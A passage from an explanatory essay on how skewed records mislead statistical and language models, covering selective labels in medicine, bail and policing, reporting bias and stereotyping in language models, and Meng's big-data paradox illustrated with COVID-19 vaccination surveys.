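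The last factor in the formula can differ a lot between groups of real patients. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, studied Florida, where they could often identify strokes that doctors had missed. Doctors missed strokes about twice as often in black patients as in others, mostly because they tested black patients less. A model trained only on the original diagnoses would underestimate the risk for the patients whose strokes doctors tend to miss.

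### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

Death is a much better label than cost or diagnosis because hospitals seldom record it wrongly, but it can still mislead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate method. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

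Another program in the project produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern, and they had no way to check for others like it.

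Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable type of model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which probably also led doctors to treat patients more urgently. A doctor could inspect each factor's effect on the prediction, and so could find the asthma effect and remove it.

Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die without intensive care and 5% would die with it, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die under ordinary care. If every patient with asthma gets intensive care, the hospital's records will show a death rate of 5% with asthma and 11% without. Both figures are correct, but a hospital deciding whom to send home needs the 20% figure, which isn't in its records because no patient with asthma went without intensive care. If the hospital sent patients with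 asthma home because of the 5% figure, four times as many of them would die.

New records would then show a higher death rate among patients with asthma, so the original pattern would disappear and the hospital would discover its mistake, but only through those deaths. The opposite happens in the police loop, where acting on the prediction produces records that seem to confirm it.

Doctors' decisions can also enter a model through its inputs. A doctor orders an uncommon blood test because they suspect something, so the order itself is informative whatever the result. A model that uses this may predict very well while partly repeating what the doctor already thought. It would do worse if doctors began to rely on it and stopped ordering the tests.

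### Outcomes of people who were never released

Every patient in the pneumonia data had an outcome, but often an institution's decision determines whether there is an outcome to record. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and Ensign and colleagues make the same point about employers and the people they hire. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this *the selective labels problem* in a paper with that title. Their main example is bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can fail to return to court.

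The missing outcomes would be a smaller problem if judges decided from the file alone, because a researcher could then compare released and jailed defendants with the same file. But a judge also sees the defendant in court. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files, and half of them have a relative in the courtroom who promises to bring them back, which nobody writes down. If the judge released everyone, 10% of this half and 50% of the other half would fail to return. The judge releases 450 defendants from the first half and 50 from the second. Of these 500 people, 70 fail to return (45 from the first half and 25 from the second), or 14%.

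A program trained on these records will learn that people with this file fail to return 14% of the time. That rate is correct for the people the judge released. The rate for all 1,000 is 30%, so a court that used the program to release everyone with this file would have more than twice as many missed hearings as it expected.

The problem also affects tests of whether a program is better than the judge. If the program recommends releasing someone the judge jailed, there's no outcome to score it by. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as the problem of evaluating a new system with data collected under the old one. It discusses recent work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that develops more rigorous ways to do this and applies them to a criminal justice case. Lakkaraju and colleagues' approach relies on some judges releasing many more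 defendants than others.

### Police records that begin with a stop

Selective labels can also make discrimination look smaller than it is. Many studies of police violence compare how often officers use force on black and white people they have stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, object that these records leave out everyone officers saw but didn't stop. If race affects who gets stopped, the black and white people in the records aren't comparable.

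Suppose officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 black pedestrians, and the two groups behave the same way. In each group, 100 people do something serious and another 100 do something trivial. Officers stop everyone who does something serious, but stop people for trivial things only if those people are black. They use force in 40% of the serious stops and 10% of the trivial ones, regardless of race.

| | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
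|---|---|---|
| Stops for serious behaviour | 100 | 100 |
| Stops for trivial behaviour | 0 | 100 |
| Uses of force | 40 | 50 |
| Force per stop | 40% | 25% |

Officers used force on ten black people who would not have been stopped if they had been white, but a researcher with only the records of stops would conclude that officers are gentler with black people. The 40% and 25% figures are accurate, but they don't measure how race affects what happens when a person meets the police.

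Knox and colleagues derive a correction. They call the share of minority stops that wouldn't have happened to a white person ρ (the Greek letter rho). Under their assumptions, the share of minority stops in which force occurred because of race is:

(force rate in minority stops − force rate in white stops) + ρ × force rate in white stops

In the example, half the stops of black pedestrians were for trivial behaviour, so ρ is 0.5. The formula gives (25% − 40%) + 0.5 × 40% = 5%, and 5% of 200 stops is the ten people.

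The economist Roland Fryer used the usual method to analyse roughly five million stops by New York police from 2003 to 2013. In these records, officers used force on black and Hispanic people 779,894 times. The usual method implies that officers wouldn't have used force in about 10% of those incidents if the person had been white. Applying the correction to the same records raises that estimate to 39%.

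How much to trust the 39% depends largely on ρ, which can't be estimated from records of stops alone because almost any value is compatible with them. Knox and colleagues took their values from earlier research. One study that compared stops with past arrests implies a value of 0.32 for black civilians, and another that compared how often searches of black and white people found evidence implies at least 0.34. The similarity is reassuring, though both studies use records from the same police department. The formula also assumes that officers never stop a white person in circumstances where they would have ignored a black or Hispanic person. A second assumption is that officers encounter each group in similar circumstances, once the analysis adjusts for things like neighbourhood. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test the second assumption without data on people the police didn't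 stop.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo have corrected their article twice. *Erratum* (2020) changes a misquoted figure for Hispanic people whom officers pushed against a wall because of their race, from 26 to at least 22 per 1,000 encounters. The usual method gives 2.4. *Corrigendum* (February 2026) reports that a coding error set ρ to 0.35 instead of 0.32 in one set of estimates for black civilians. Fixing the error changes those estimates slightly but does not change the conclusions.

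*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) raised a more serious challenge, arguing that discrimination in an early decision doesn't prevent researchers from measuring discrimination in a later one. Its main example is a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge the person. Even if the arrest was discriminatory, it happened before the prosecutor learned the person's race, so a researcher can still ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently if the report had given another race. The researcher can answer that question if they can see everything that both influenced the prosecutor and differed between the racial groups, a condition the paper calls *subset ignorability*.

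This argument works well for prosecutors who have only a written report, but it's weaker for police violence, and Knox and colleagues' article already contains a reply. They consider almost the same quantity, the effect of race on force if the stop happens regardless, and reject the assumption needed to estimate it. An officer's suspicion or sense of threat affects both the decision to stop someone and the decision to use force, and the officer's own report is rarely a reliable record of it. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that their framework could extend to an officer who makes both decisions, for example if a driver's licence changes the officer's first impression of the driver's race. But they would still need a record of whatever else influenced the officer.

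Part of the dispute is about which target quantity matters. In the invented example, officers treat people identically once they have stopped them, so the answer to Gaebler and colleagues' question is that race has no effect on force. A researcher could find this by comparing serious stops across racial groups, if the records showed which stops were serious. The answer to Knox and colleagues' question is ten people. Both answers are right, but comparing 25% with 40% gives the wrong answer to either question. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) shows that, with only records of stops, even a correct estimate of the effect among people whom police stopped can't reveal the effect among everyone they encountered.

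## What language models learn from skewed counts

A language model can copy a skewed frequency in its corpus, exaggerate it, or correct it by giving an answer closer to the world than its training text. To tell which has happened, researchers need the corpus statistic, the model's answer and a reference figure. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that women hold 30% of the jobs in an occupation but make up only 20% of the people in it whom the corpus mentions. A model that answers 20% has copied the corpus, one that answers 10% has exaggerated the skew, and one that answers 28% has corrected most of the error. Many studies have no count of the corpus, so they can show that an answer is wrong but not that the corpus caused the error.

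### What the training rewards

Pre-training rewards a model for matching its corpus, without checking either against the world. The usual score is the *cross-entropy*, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word that came next, and a lower score is better.

In the invented town, the rare event makes up 0.1% of events but 83% of write-ups. When predicting which kind of event a write-up describes, a model gets a cross-entropy of about 0.45 if it gives the rare event a probability of 83%, and about 5.8 if it uses the event's true frequency in the town, 0.1%. Training will therefore push the model strongly toward 83%.

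If the corpus also includes an almanac that gives the event's rate as 1 in 1,000, a model needs that number to predict the almanac. It can learn one frequency for stories about the town and another for statements about rates. When someone asks how often the event happens, the model's answer will depend on which kind of text the question resembles.

Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that a model trained only to predict text has no basis for separating knowledge from prejudice. He gives three statements about nurses that are statistically true in America today: a nurse is a kind of healthcare worker, a nurse is likely to wear blue at work, and a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what "nurse" means. The second just happens to be true, and it's harmless to use it when guessing who is a nurse.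 The third also just happens to be true, but it would be at the very least rude to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit because of their clothes. In a corpus, all three show up as words that occur together more often than chance would predict. "Nurse" appears near "hospital" because of its meaning and near "she" because of how society divides up work.

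He doubts that post-training can repair this. The main method adjusts a model toward answers that people rate highly, but also penalises it for moving too far from its pre-trained state, because otherwise the output can become gibberish that still earns a high score. Developers therefore have to weaken the harmful associations without damaging the useful ones, and they can't see clearly where either kind is stored.

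In a short note, Downes, a Canadian writer on learning and technology, questions the central premise that models cannot distinguish facts about meaning from statistical generalisations. He doesn't develop the point, but there is a good case for it. People often write "he is a nurse" and almost never describe a nurse who has nothing to do with health care. Web text also includes dictionaries, employment statistics and complaints from female doctors whom patients took for nurses. All of this is evidence about which associations are definitions, which ones vary and which ones people resent, and it can help a model predict the text.

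Resnik concedes that he has no proof, and that a model may describe the difference correctly when asked about it. But he argues that a correct description reveals little about the associations behind the model's other outputs. He cites work by Hofmann and colleagues, in which models described African Americans flatteringly when asked directly but still showed prejudice against African American dialect. He adds that his conclusions could change for models trained on carefully selected text, or on evidence other than text.

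A reader of Language Log's *Stochastic parrots extended*, a blog post about the paper, objected to the party example. The reader asked why it is wrong to think that a woman in a room of surgeons and nurses is probably a nurse, if most of the women there are nurses. Resnik agreed that this was a subtler case than assuming that she *is* one. He tentatively answered that the problem is using P(nurse | woman) when P(nurse | woman, and everything else known about her) is available. A bank that estimates the risk of default from group membership alone ignores the rest of the application. People accept this for some groups, such as those who wear blue to work, but not for others.

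Resnik's argument therefore mixes a normative claim with a descriptive one. The normative claim is about which associations are acceptable to use, and word counts can at most show what people have written about that. Experiments can test the descriptive claim, which is about whether a model can distinguish how often people mention something from how often it is true.

### Yellow bananas

Colour makes a good test because people agree about it and seldom mention it. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) paid people to rate how often each of 521 familiar objects comes in each of 11 colours, which gave them a reference independent of any text. They also counted how often each colour appears directly before each object's name. In the book collection,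 writers attached a colour to about 20% of mentions of things that come in any colour, such as shirts, but to fewer than 6% of mentions of things with one typical colour, such as carrots. The most frequently mentioned colour was correct for only 44% of the single-colour objects.

The language models of the day did no better, with GPT-2 naming the right colour for 40% of the single-colour objects and RoBERTa, another model from 2019, for 43%. Their probabilities were closer to the distribution in text than to people's judgments, so they had mostly copied the corpus. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, had found more mixed results for actions, outcomes and properties. Models were better than raw counts at recognising common things that people don't bother to mention, but they overestimated very rare things even more than raw counts did.

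Much larger models did better than the counts. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 and Google's PaLM on the same 521 objects by asking each model to complete sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". The table shows how often the top answer was right, with and without five worked examples in the prompt.

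| | All objects | Single-colour objects |
|---|---|---|
| Counts in Google's books | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 36% | 40% |
| GPT-3 (about 175 billion), no examples | 56% | 71% |
| GPT-3, five examples | 63% | 82% |
| PaLM (540 billion), no examples | 43% | 53% |
| PaLM, five examples | 65% | 81% |

Even these figures slightly understate the larger models' performance. When Liu and colleagues examined ten of PaLM's errors on single-colour objects, they judged only one to be a clear mistake (red picnic baskets) and blamed the others on ambiguous questions or the way the data set was built.

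Five examples can't teach a model the colours of hundreds of objects. PaLM must already have learned most of them from its corpus, and the examples mainly changed what learned information it used to answer. A wrong answer to one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned only the skewed frequencies in its corpus.

By the three-number test, the larger versions of PaLM also corrected for the skewed counts. Between the smallest and largest versions, the correlation with people's judgments rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while the correlation with the book counts fell from 0.62 to 0.60.

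But the statistic the models corrected was crude. The counts include only colours next to the object's name, in books that may differ from the training data. Liu and colleagues point out that the typical colour may appear in longer passages, and that writers may use words like "most" mainly with typical colours. The larger models may therefore have found a better corpus statistic without going beyond the text. This makes no difference to someone who wants to know the colour of a banana, but it matters for subjects where nobody has written down the ordinary truth, as with the photographs whose captions hardly ever mention what is to the left of what.

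Pictures can supply some of what text leaves out. Paik and colleagues also tested CLIP, which is trained on images and their captions, and found that this training reduced but did not eliminate the effect of reporting bias on colour.

### Facts that lose to common associations

A model can also give a wrong answer while having the right fact available. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. A typical question describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did *not* formulate special relativity, and asks whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. Special relativity is so strongly associated with Einstein that a model may choose him despite the "not". Across 2,925 such questions, eight setups of GPT, Gemini, Claude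 and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time. In many of these cases, the model had answered correctly when asked about the deciding fact separately.

The researchers also wrote 500 everyday questions in which the tempting answer is impossible. One inspiration was the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, as people usually do for short distances, but the car has to be there to be washed. On the 500 questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues chose questions likely to cause mistakes, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but the spread between models suggests that the problem is far from fixed.

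Their explanation is that frequent associations in the corpus outweigh rarer ones. In simplified form, they derive:

odds of the tempting answer ≥ (frequency of the tempting association / frequency of the correct one) × (a factor of at least 1)

The derivation assumes that the details of the question don't change the relative weight of the two candidates. This nearly assumes the result, since the puzzle is why a model would ignore those details. Nobody can check the frequencies, because the tested models' training data aren't public. The experiments do show that a model can state a fact and fail to use it, which is a bigger problem for Resnik's critics than the colour results are.

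### Training on right and wrong answers

It's hard to know how often each claim appears in an ordinary corpus. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoided this problem by writing the corpora. The main ones contain 5,000 mathematical problems, each solved twice, once correctly and once with an error. A model that reproduces these frequencies will give half its probability to the correct solution and half to wrong ones. If it gives more than half to the correct solution, something in the training favours truth.

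The usual way to test for this is to compare the correct solution with one wrong solution and see which the model finds more probable. That method inflates the result. Suppose a wrong solution could take ten forms, and a model that can't predict which one will appear divides its probability evenly among them. It gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one. The correct solution beats any single rival by ten to one, although the model has done nothing except match the overall frequencies. Krestnikov therefore adds up every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have produced:

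share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong solutions)

Pure copying gives a share of 50%, however many forms the errors can take.

With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59.0% share of the probability. The share rises to 77.6% if the correct solution is scored only against the wrong solution in the corpus, and the correct solution wins 87.4% of the usual pairwise comparisons. The model does prefer the truth at this size, but these two older measures make its margin over 50% look three or four times as large. Smaller models showed no preference on this corpus, though they also gave probability to solutions that never appeared in it, which lowers their scores. When the corpus contained four random errors for every correct solution, models with 86 million parameters gave the correct one a share of about 36%, while copying the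 corpus frequencies would give 20%.

The preference for correct solutions disappeared when the errors were systematic. In another corpus, all the wrong solutions to each type of problem came from a single false rule. After adjusting for differences in length, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a share of 49.3%. The preference also disappeared for Wikipedia paragraphs in which a program had replaced every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". Models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when systematic errors outnumbered correct solutions by three to two, and in 90% when the ratio was four to one.

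Errors don't have to follow a single rule to affect a model. In a further experiment, the wrong answer depended on a digit in the problem, in a way that a model could learn. The correct answer's share fell to 43–45% in models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, compared with 54–57% when the errors were unpredictable. The correct answer still received more probability than the wrong answer in the corpus, so the models had not simply adopted the false system, but they may have become less certain of the true one.

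The paper's title refers to an explanation that Krestnikov no longer defends. The idea was that training rewards short descriptions of the data, so a model might learn the truth because one true rule takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated mistakes. Krestnikov tested this in two experiments, and neither supported it once the scoring included all the possible errors. The main finding also has an unexplained exception. When a single consistent error affected only the first multiplication in each problem, it was less favored than the correct solution, which got 55.6%.

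The models are small and the subject is school mathematics, so it's uncertain how far the results carry over to models trained on the web. If they do, a model could learn an institution's systematic errors, such as doctors missing strokes mostly in black patients, as easily as the truth. Reporting bias is worse because it can mislead a model without any false statements. Even a strong preference for true sentences would not help a model that learns from a thousand true reports of plane crashes and none of safe landings.

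Models may also pick up clues about which sources to trust. Krestnikov cites Joshi and colleagues, who link a model's truthfulness to the kinds of author in its pre-training data, and Li and colleagues, who found that models trained on conflicting claims tend to follow the more formal text. Formality might help a model choose an encyclopedia over a rumour, but it wouldn't help with an arrest file, which is as formal as a census.

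### A million and a half invented workers

Outside the laboratory, models' errors follow a stranger pattern than copying the training data would produce. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2026), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium to invent profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. Each request was separate, so a model couldn't balance one profile against another, and the prompt did not mention diversity. The researchers then compared more than 1.5 million profiles with official US labour statistics for 2023.

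Averages alone would not show whether a group is missing everywhere or crowded into a few jobs, so the researchers also used regression. This can be pictured as a graph with one dot for each occupation, with a group's official share on the horizontal axis and its share in the models' profiles on the vertical axis. If the models were accurate, every dot would lie on the diagonal. The *shift* is how far the fitted curve lies above or below the diagonal at the group's median occupation. The *slope* measures how quickly the models' share rises with the official one. The models exaggerate the differences between occupations if the slope is above 1 and flatten them if it is below 1.

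| Group | Average gap, in percentage points | Shift, in percentage points | Slope minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | +1.13 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | −0.89 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | +0.43 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | +2.10 |

For Asian workers, the small shift and steep slope mean the surplus is concentrated in certain jobs. Mistral's share of Asian biologists was 87 points too high, and DeepSeek's share of Asian librarians was 82 points too high. In a typical occupation, three of the four models slightly underrepresented Asian workers, and only Gemini overrepresented them. Black workers were nearly absent from most occupations and appeared mainly in a few, such as security guard and bus driver, so their low slope doesn't mean the models treated them more evenly. A nine-point shortfall is also much more serious for a small group than for a large one.

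The white shortfall comes partly from how workers are labeled. The official statistics can count the same worker as both white and Hispanic, but the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their workers. This is probably why the four average gaps add up to −11 instead of zero. Double counting could account for about a third of the 31-point shortfall, but it can't explain why all four models made nearly every housekeeper Hispanic.

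The models were even more uniform about gender. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, and GPT-4 gave 99% of them the same one. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most profiles had the gender that is less common in the job, usually female. Women are 23% of American chefs, but all four models made most of their chefs women. Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in reality. In the occupations where the researchers could compare pay, men earn a median of $7,592 more, but three of the four models typically gave men and women identical salaries.

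Racial variety was a poor guide to accuracy. Gemini's workers were about as racially mixed within each occupation as real workers are, but Gemini underrepresented white workers more than any other model did, by 44 points in a typical occupation. The regression is less reliable for gender. It gives a shift of −6.1 points for women when the four models are combined, although three of them individually have shifts of between +7 and +11.

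Van der Linden and colleagues think the shared patterns come from shared sources, such as web text, and the reversals in some models come from developers' efforts to increase diversity. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't count anything in the training data or test the models before post-training, so they can't distinguish the effects of training data from those of post-training. The shared patterns could also come from similar post-training at the four companies, or from the models all reacting in the same way to the prompt. The researchers acknowledge the problem with the prompt, and they can't fully rerun the test because some of the models have been retired.

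### The likeliest answer and the ideal one

Some of this exaggeration may come from how a model chooses its answers rather than from a wrong estimate. Suppose women hold 60% of the jobs in an occupation and a model has learned this exactly. If it picks each profile's gender in proportion to that share, about 600 of 1,000 profiles will describe women. If it always picks the most likely gender, all 1,000 will. A researcher who sees only the profiles will conclude that the model has exaggerated the share by 40 points.

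Training can encourage this habit. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting uncertainty, so developers who train for high scores reward confident guessing. The same incentive favours the majority answer. If 80% of the workers in a job are women, someone guessing each worker's gender will be right 80% of the time by always guessing "woman", but only 68% of the time by guessing "woman" for a random 80% of them.

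Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe how post-training causes *mode collapse*, in which a model keeps returning the same typical answer. Several models asked for a joke about coffee, for example, keep giving the same one. Their technique, Verbalized Sampling, is to prompt the model for several answers along with their probabilities. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, this makes the output of models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini more varied without any retraining. Post-training can't have destroyed that variety if a change of wording is enough to bring it back.

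Van der Linden and colleagues suggest a similar test, asking for "a random" engineer instead of "a typical" one. It would also help to ask each model what percentage of engineers are women. A model that answers correctly but invents only male engineers has a problem with sampling, while one that gives the wrong percentage has a problem with what it learned or how post-training changed it. Neither habit explains the results for chefs, though, because a model that had learned the true share and always gave the likeliest answer would have made every chef a man.

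Answers can also drift toward what people consider desirable. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, argue that a model's responses are partly descriptive and partly prescriptive, mixing what is common with what is ideal. In an early version of the work, *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), they asked GPT-4 for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, then for the ideal number, then for the first number that came to mind. With randomness turned off, the answers were 3.5, 2 and 2.5. They measured the lean toward the ideal as:

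(average − first number) / (average − ideal) = (3.5 − 2.5) / (3.5 − 2) ≈ 0.67

A result of 0 would mean that the first number equals the average, and 1 that it equals the ideal.

They repeated this for other subjects, and in 24 of the 36 with consistent answers, the first number was on the ideal side of the average. That is weak evidence, since tossing a coin 36 times gives at least 24 heads about 3% of the time. Some of the numbers are also hard to believe, such as the 3.7 that the early version gives as the first answer for calories eaten in a day.

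A second experiment is more convincing because it used an invented hobby called "glubbing". The prompt listed 100 people's weekly glubbing hours, which averaged about 45, and gave each person a grade. In one version, more glubbing was healthy and earned better grades, and in another it was harmful and earned worse ones. GPT-4 estimated the average fairly accurately in both versions, but the first number it gave leaned toward the healthier amount.

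GPT-4 can't have copied the lean from a corpus statistic about glubbing, because none exists. It may have learned a general habit from text, since people show the same tendency in similar experiments, or it may have acquired the habit in post-training. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. "The first number that comes to mind" isn't a claim about the average, so the answer isn't an error in itself. It becomes one when somebody treats a model's spontaneous answers as a sample of how people behave, as a company might if it replaced a survey with customers simulated by a model.

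### Diseases in text, in models and in people

In medicine, researchers can sometimes compare both the training data and the model with the world, because health statistics give the actual prevalence of many diseases by race and sex. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) measured how often diseases and demographic groups appear together in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. It compared these counts with how models represent the prevalence of each disease across these groups and with its real prevalence in the United States. The models' representations matched the real figures poorly.

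Language models gave inconsistent answers when asked about the same diseases in different languages. The share of Americans with a disease doesn't depend on the language of the question, so a researcher could know that at least some of the answers were wrong without having a reference figure. Various post-training methods barely reduced the inconsistency, which is evidence against blaming post-training for the whole problem.

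*Cross-Care* can compare models with a known body of text, which is harder to do with commercial models. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) follows up earlier findings that GPT-4 showed racial and gender bias when it invented patients, recommended tests and made diagnoses. It measures how strongly diseases are associated with groups in data sets that developers often use for training, and compares these associations with GPT-4's output and with US prevalence. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's training data. If these data sets and the output overrepresent the same group, the training data is a plausible cause, though a model that always invents the most typical patient could produce the same result from accurate statistics.

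The surest way to show that a corpus causes a bias is to change the corpus and keep everything else the same, and *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) comes close to doing this. It compared models trained on a medical corpus of 89 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), put together for the study, with models trained on two general web collections. It then tested whether a patient's demographic group changed the models' tendency to prescribe opioids. Models trained on the medical text prescribed too readily for patients described as American Indian, Alaska Native, Middle Eastern or North African, and too reluctantly for the elderly. Models trained on web text had different biases, so restricting the training data to medicine changed the biases but did not remove them. The design of the network also affected the pattern, often unpredictably, so the same corpus can lead to different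 errors in different models.

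## Why more data does not help, and how a true figure can be recovered

Collecting more of a skewed record may not correct the skew. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) begins with an agency's question about whether to trust a survey of 5% of a population or an administrative file covering 80% of it. The answer depends on how people came to be in the file, and Meng found an exact formula for how much that matters.

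### An identity for the error

Give each person in a population a number R, which is 1 if the record includes them and 0 if it doesn't. Let G be whatever someone wants to average, such as 1 for people who support a candidate and 0 for everyone else. The average of R is f, the share of the population in the record. The average of G among people in the record is the average of R × G divided by f, so the record's error is:

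error = (average of R × G) / f − average of G = (average of R × G − f × average of G) / f

The top of the last fraction is the covariance of R and G, which is positive if people with a higher G are more likely to be in the record. A covariance equals the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), because R is always 0 or 1. Writing σ for the standard deviation of G gives Meng's identity:

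error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

This ρ is a correlation, whereas the ρ in Knox, Lowe and Mummolo's formula for police stops was a share. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however people got into the record, as long as the recorded values are correct.

Suppose that half of a country's 230 million eligible voters support a candidate, so σ is 0.5, and that 1% of them, or 2.3 million people, are in the record. If ρ is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of n people typically has an error of about σ/√n, which equals 2.5 points when n is about 400, so the record is about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people.

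In this example, a correlation of only 0.005 means that 1.05% of supporters and 0.95% of everyone else are in the record, so supporters make up 52.5% of it. Recruiting more people in the same way doesn't help. If twice as many people in each group take part, the rates are 2.1% and 1.9%, and supporters are still 52.5% of the record. Even if the rates reach 84% and 76%, so that the record covers 80% of the population, it is no better than a random sample of 400. The larger f would reduce the error if ρ stayed the same, but ρ has risen to 0.1, which cancels the gain.

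The same applies to text. A second trillion words from the same web would mention plane crashes and car crashes in roughly the same ratio as the first. In the invented town described at the start, where a rare event made up 83% of the write-ups, ρ was about 0.65.

Random sampling works because it keeps ρ to around 1 divided by the square root of the population size. For the roughly 140 million Americans who voted in 2016, that is 0.00008, about a sixtieth of 0.005. Meng doubts that people who choose whether to answer could produce so small a correlation except by a miracle.

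The usual margin of error is also misleading for a large skewed record. With 2.3 million answers, the standard formula gives a margin of about 0.06 points, when the real error is 2.5 points. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". Such an error is realistic. Meng estimates from a large survey of the 2016 US election that ρ was about −0.005 for saying one would vote for Donald Trump, so the survey's raw figures understated his support.

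### Two large surveys of vaccination

Nobody can calculate ρ from the record alone, because everyone in it has an R of 1. The calculation also needs a reference figure. For COVID-19 vaccination, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) provided one by counting the doses that states reported. Several surveys also asked people whether they had been vaccinated. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three of these surveys with the CDC's count for the first months of 2021.

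| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The CDC's count may contain errors, but even if it were wrong by 5%, the Facebook survey would still have been at least 14 points too high. The Axios–Ipsos survey's margins of error were much wider and included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

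Much of the difference came from recruitment. Facebook invited its own active users. The Census Bureau contacted households for which it had an email address or mobile number, about 81% of those on its list. Ipsos recruited from a list of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. In one round, only 21 of its 995 respondents came from this offline group, but dropping them would have raised the estimate by half a point.

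Small surveys aren't always more accurate. Bradley and colleagues also checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the CDC's figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with vaccination records and found a median error of 9.8 percentage points among adults under 60. Of the 29 surveys with a statistically significant error, 24 overestimated vaccination.

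*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an early version of the American comparison, objects that Meng's framework covers only errors in who takes part, though surveys also go wrong in other ways. This is a fair point about what ρ means, because Bradley and colleagues calculate it from the total error, which includes wrong answers as well as missing people. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) adds that mistakes in the benchmark also affect ρ. Neither point makes the 17-point error smaller.

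The reply also argues that ρ is a poor guide to whether a survey is good enough for tracking trends, which was one of the Facebook survey's stated purposes. The evidence is mixed. Both large surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising. The Facebook survey's ranking of the states agreed only weakly with the CDC's in March (a rank correlation of 0.31) but agreed well by May (0.78).

### Different worlds with the same record

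Without a benchmark, the problem is worse than a lack of precision. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they support a policy, and 100 of them answer, 60 with yes and 40 with no. All three of these worlds would produce exactly those answers:

| True supporters | Supporters who answer | Opponents who answer |
|---|---|---|
| 300 of 1,000 | 60 of 300 (20%) | 40 of 700 (6%) |
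| 600 of 1,000 | 60 of 600 (10%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| 900 of 1,000 | 60 of 900 (7%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

Support could be anywhere from 6% to 96%, depending on the 900 people who didn't answer. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the same kind would leave only one possible value. Support isn't identifiable here, because whether people answer may depend on what they would say. Asking a million people in the same way would leave the same range. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) studies this kind of limit for data that people generate in daily life, by calculating how much the possible worlds consistent with that data can differ. Like Meng, it finds that collecting more data does little to make up for poor data quality.

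Choosing between the worlds requires information from outside the record. Researchers have found several sources of it, and each requires an assumption that can't be confirmed from the record.

### Weighting answers to match the population

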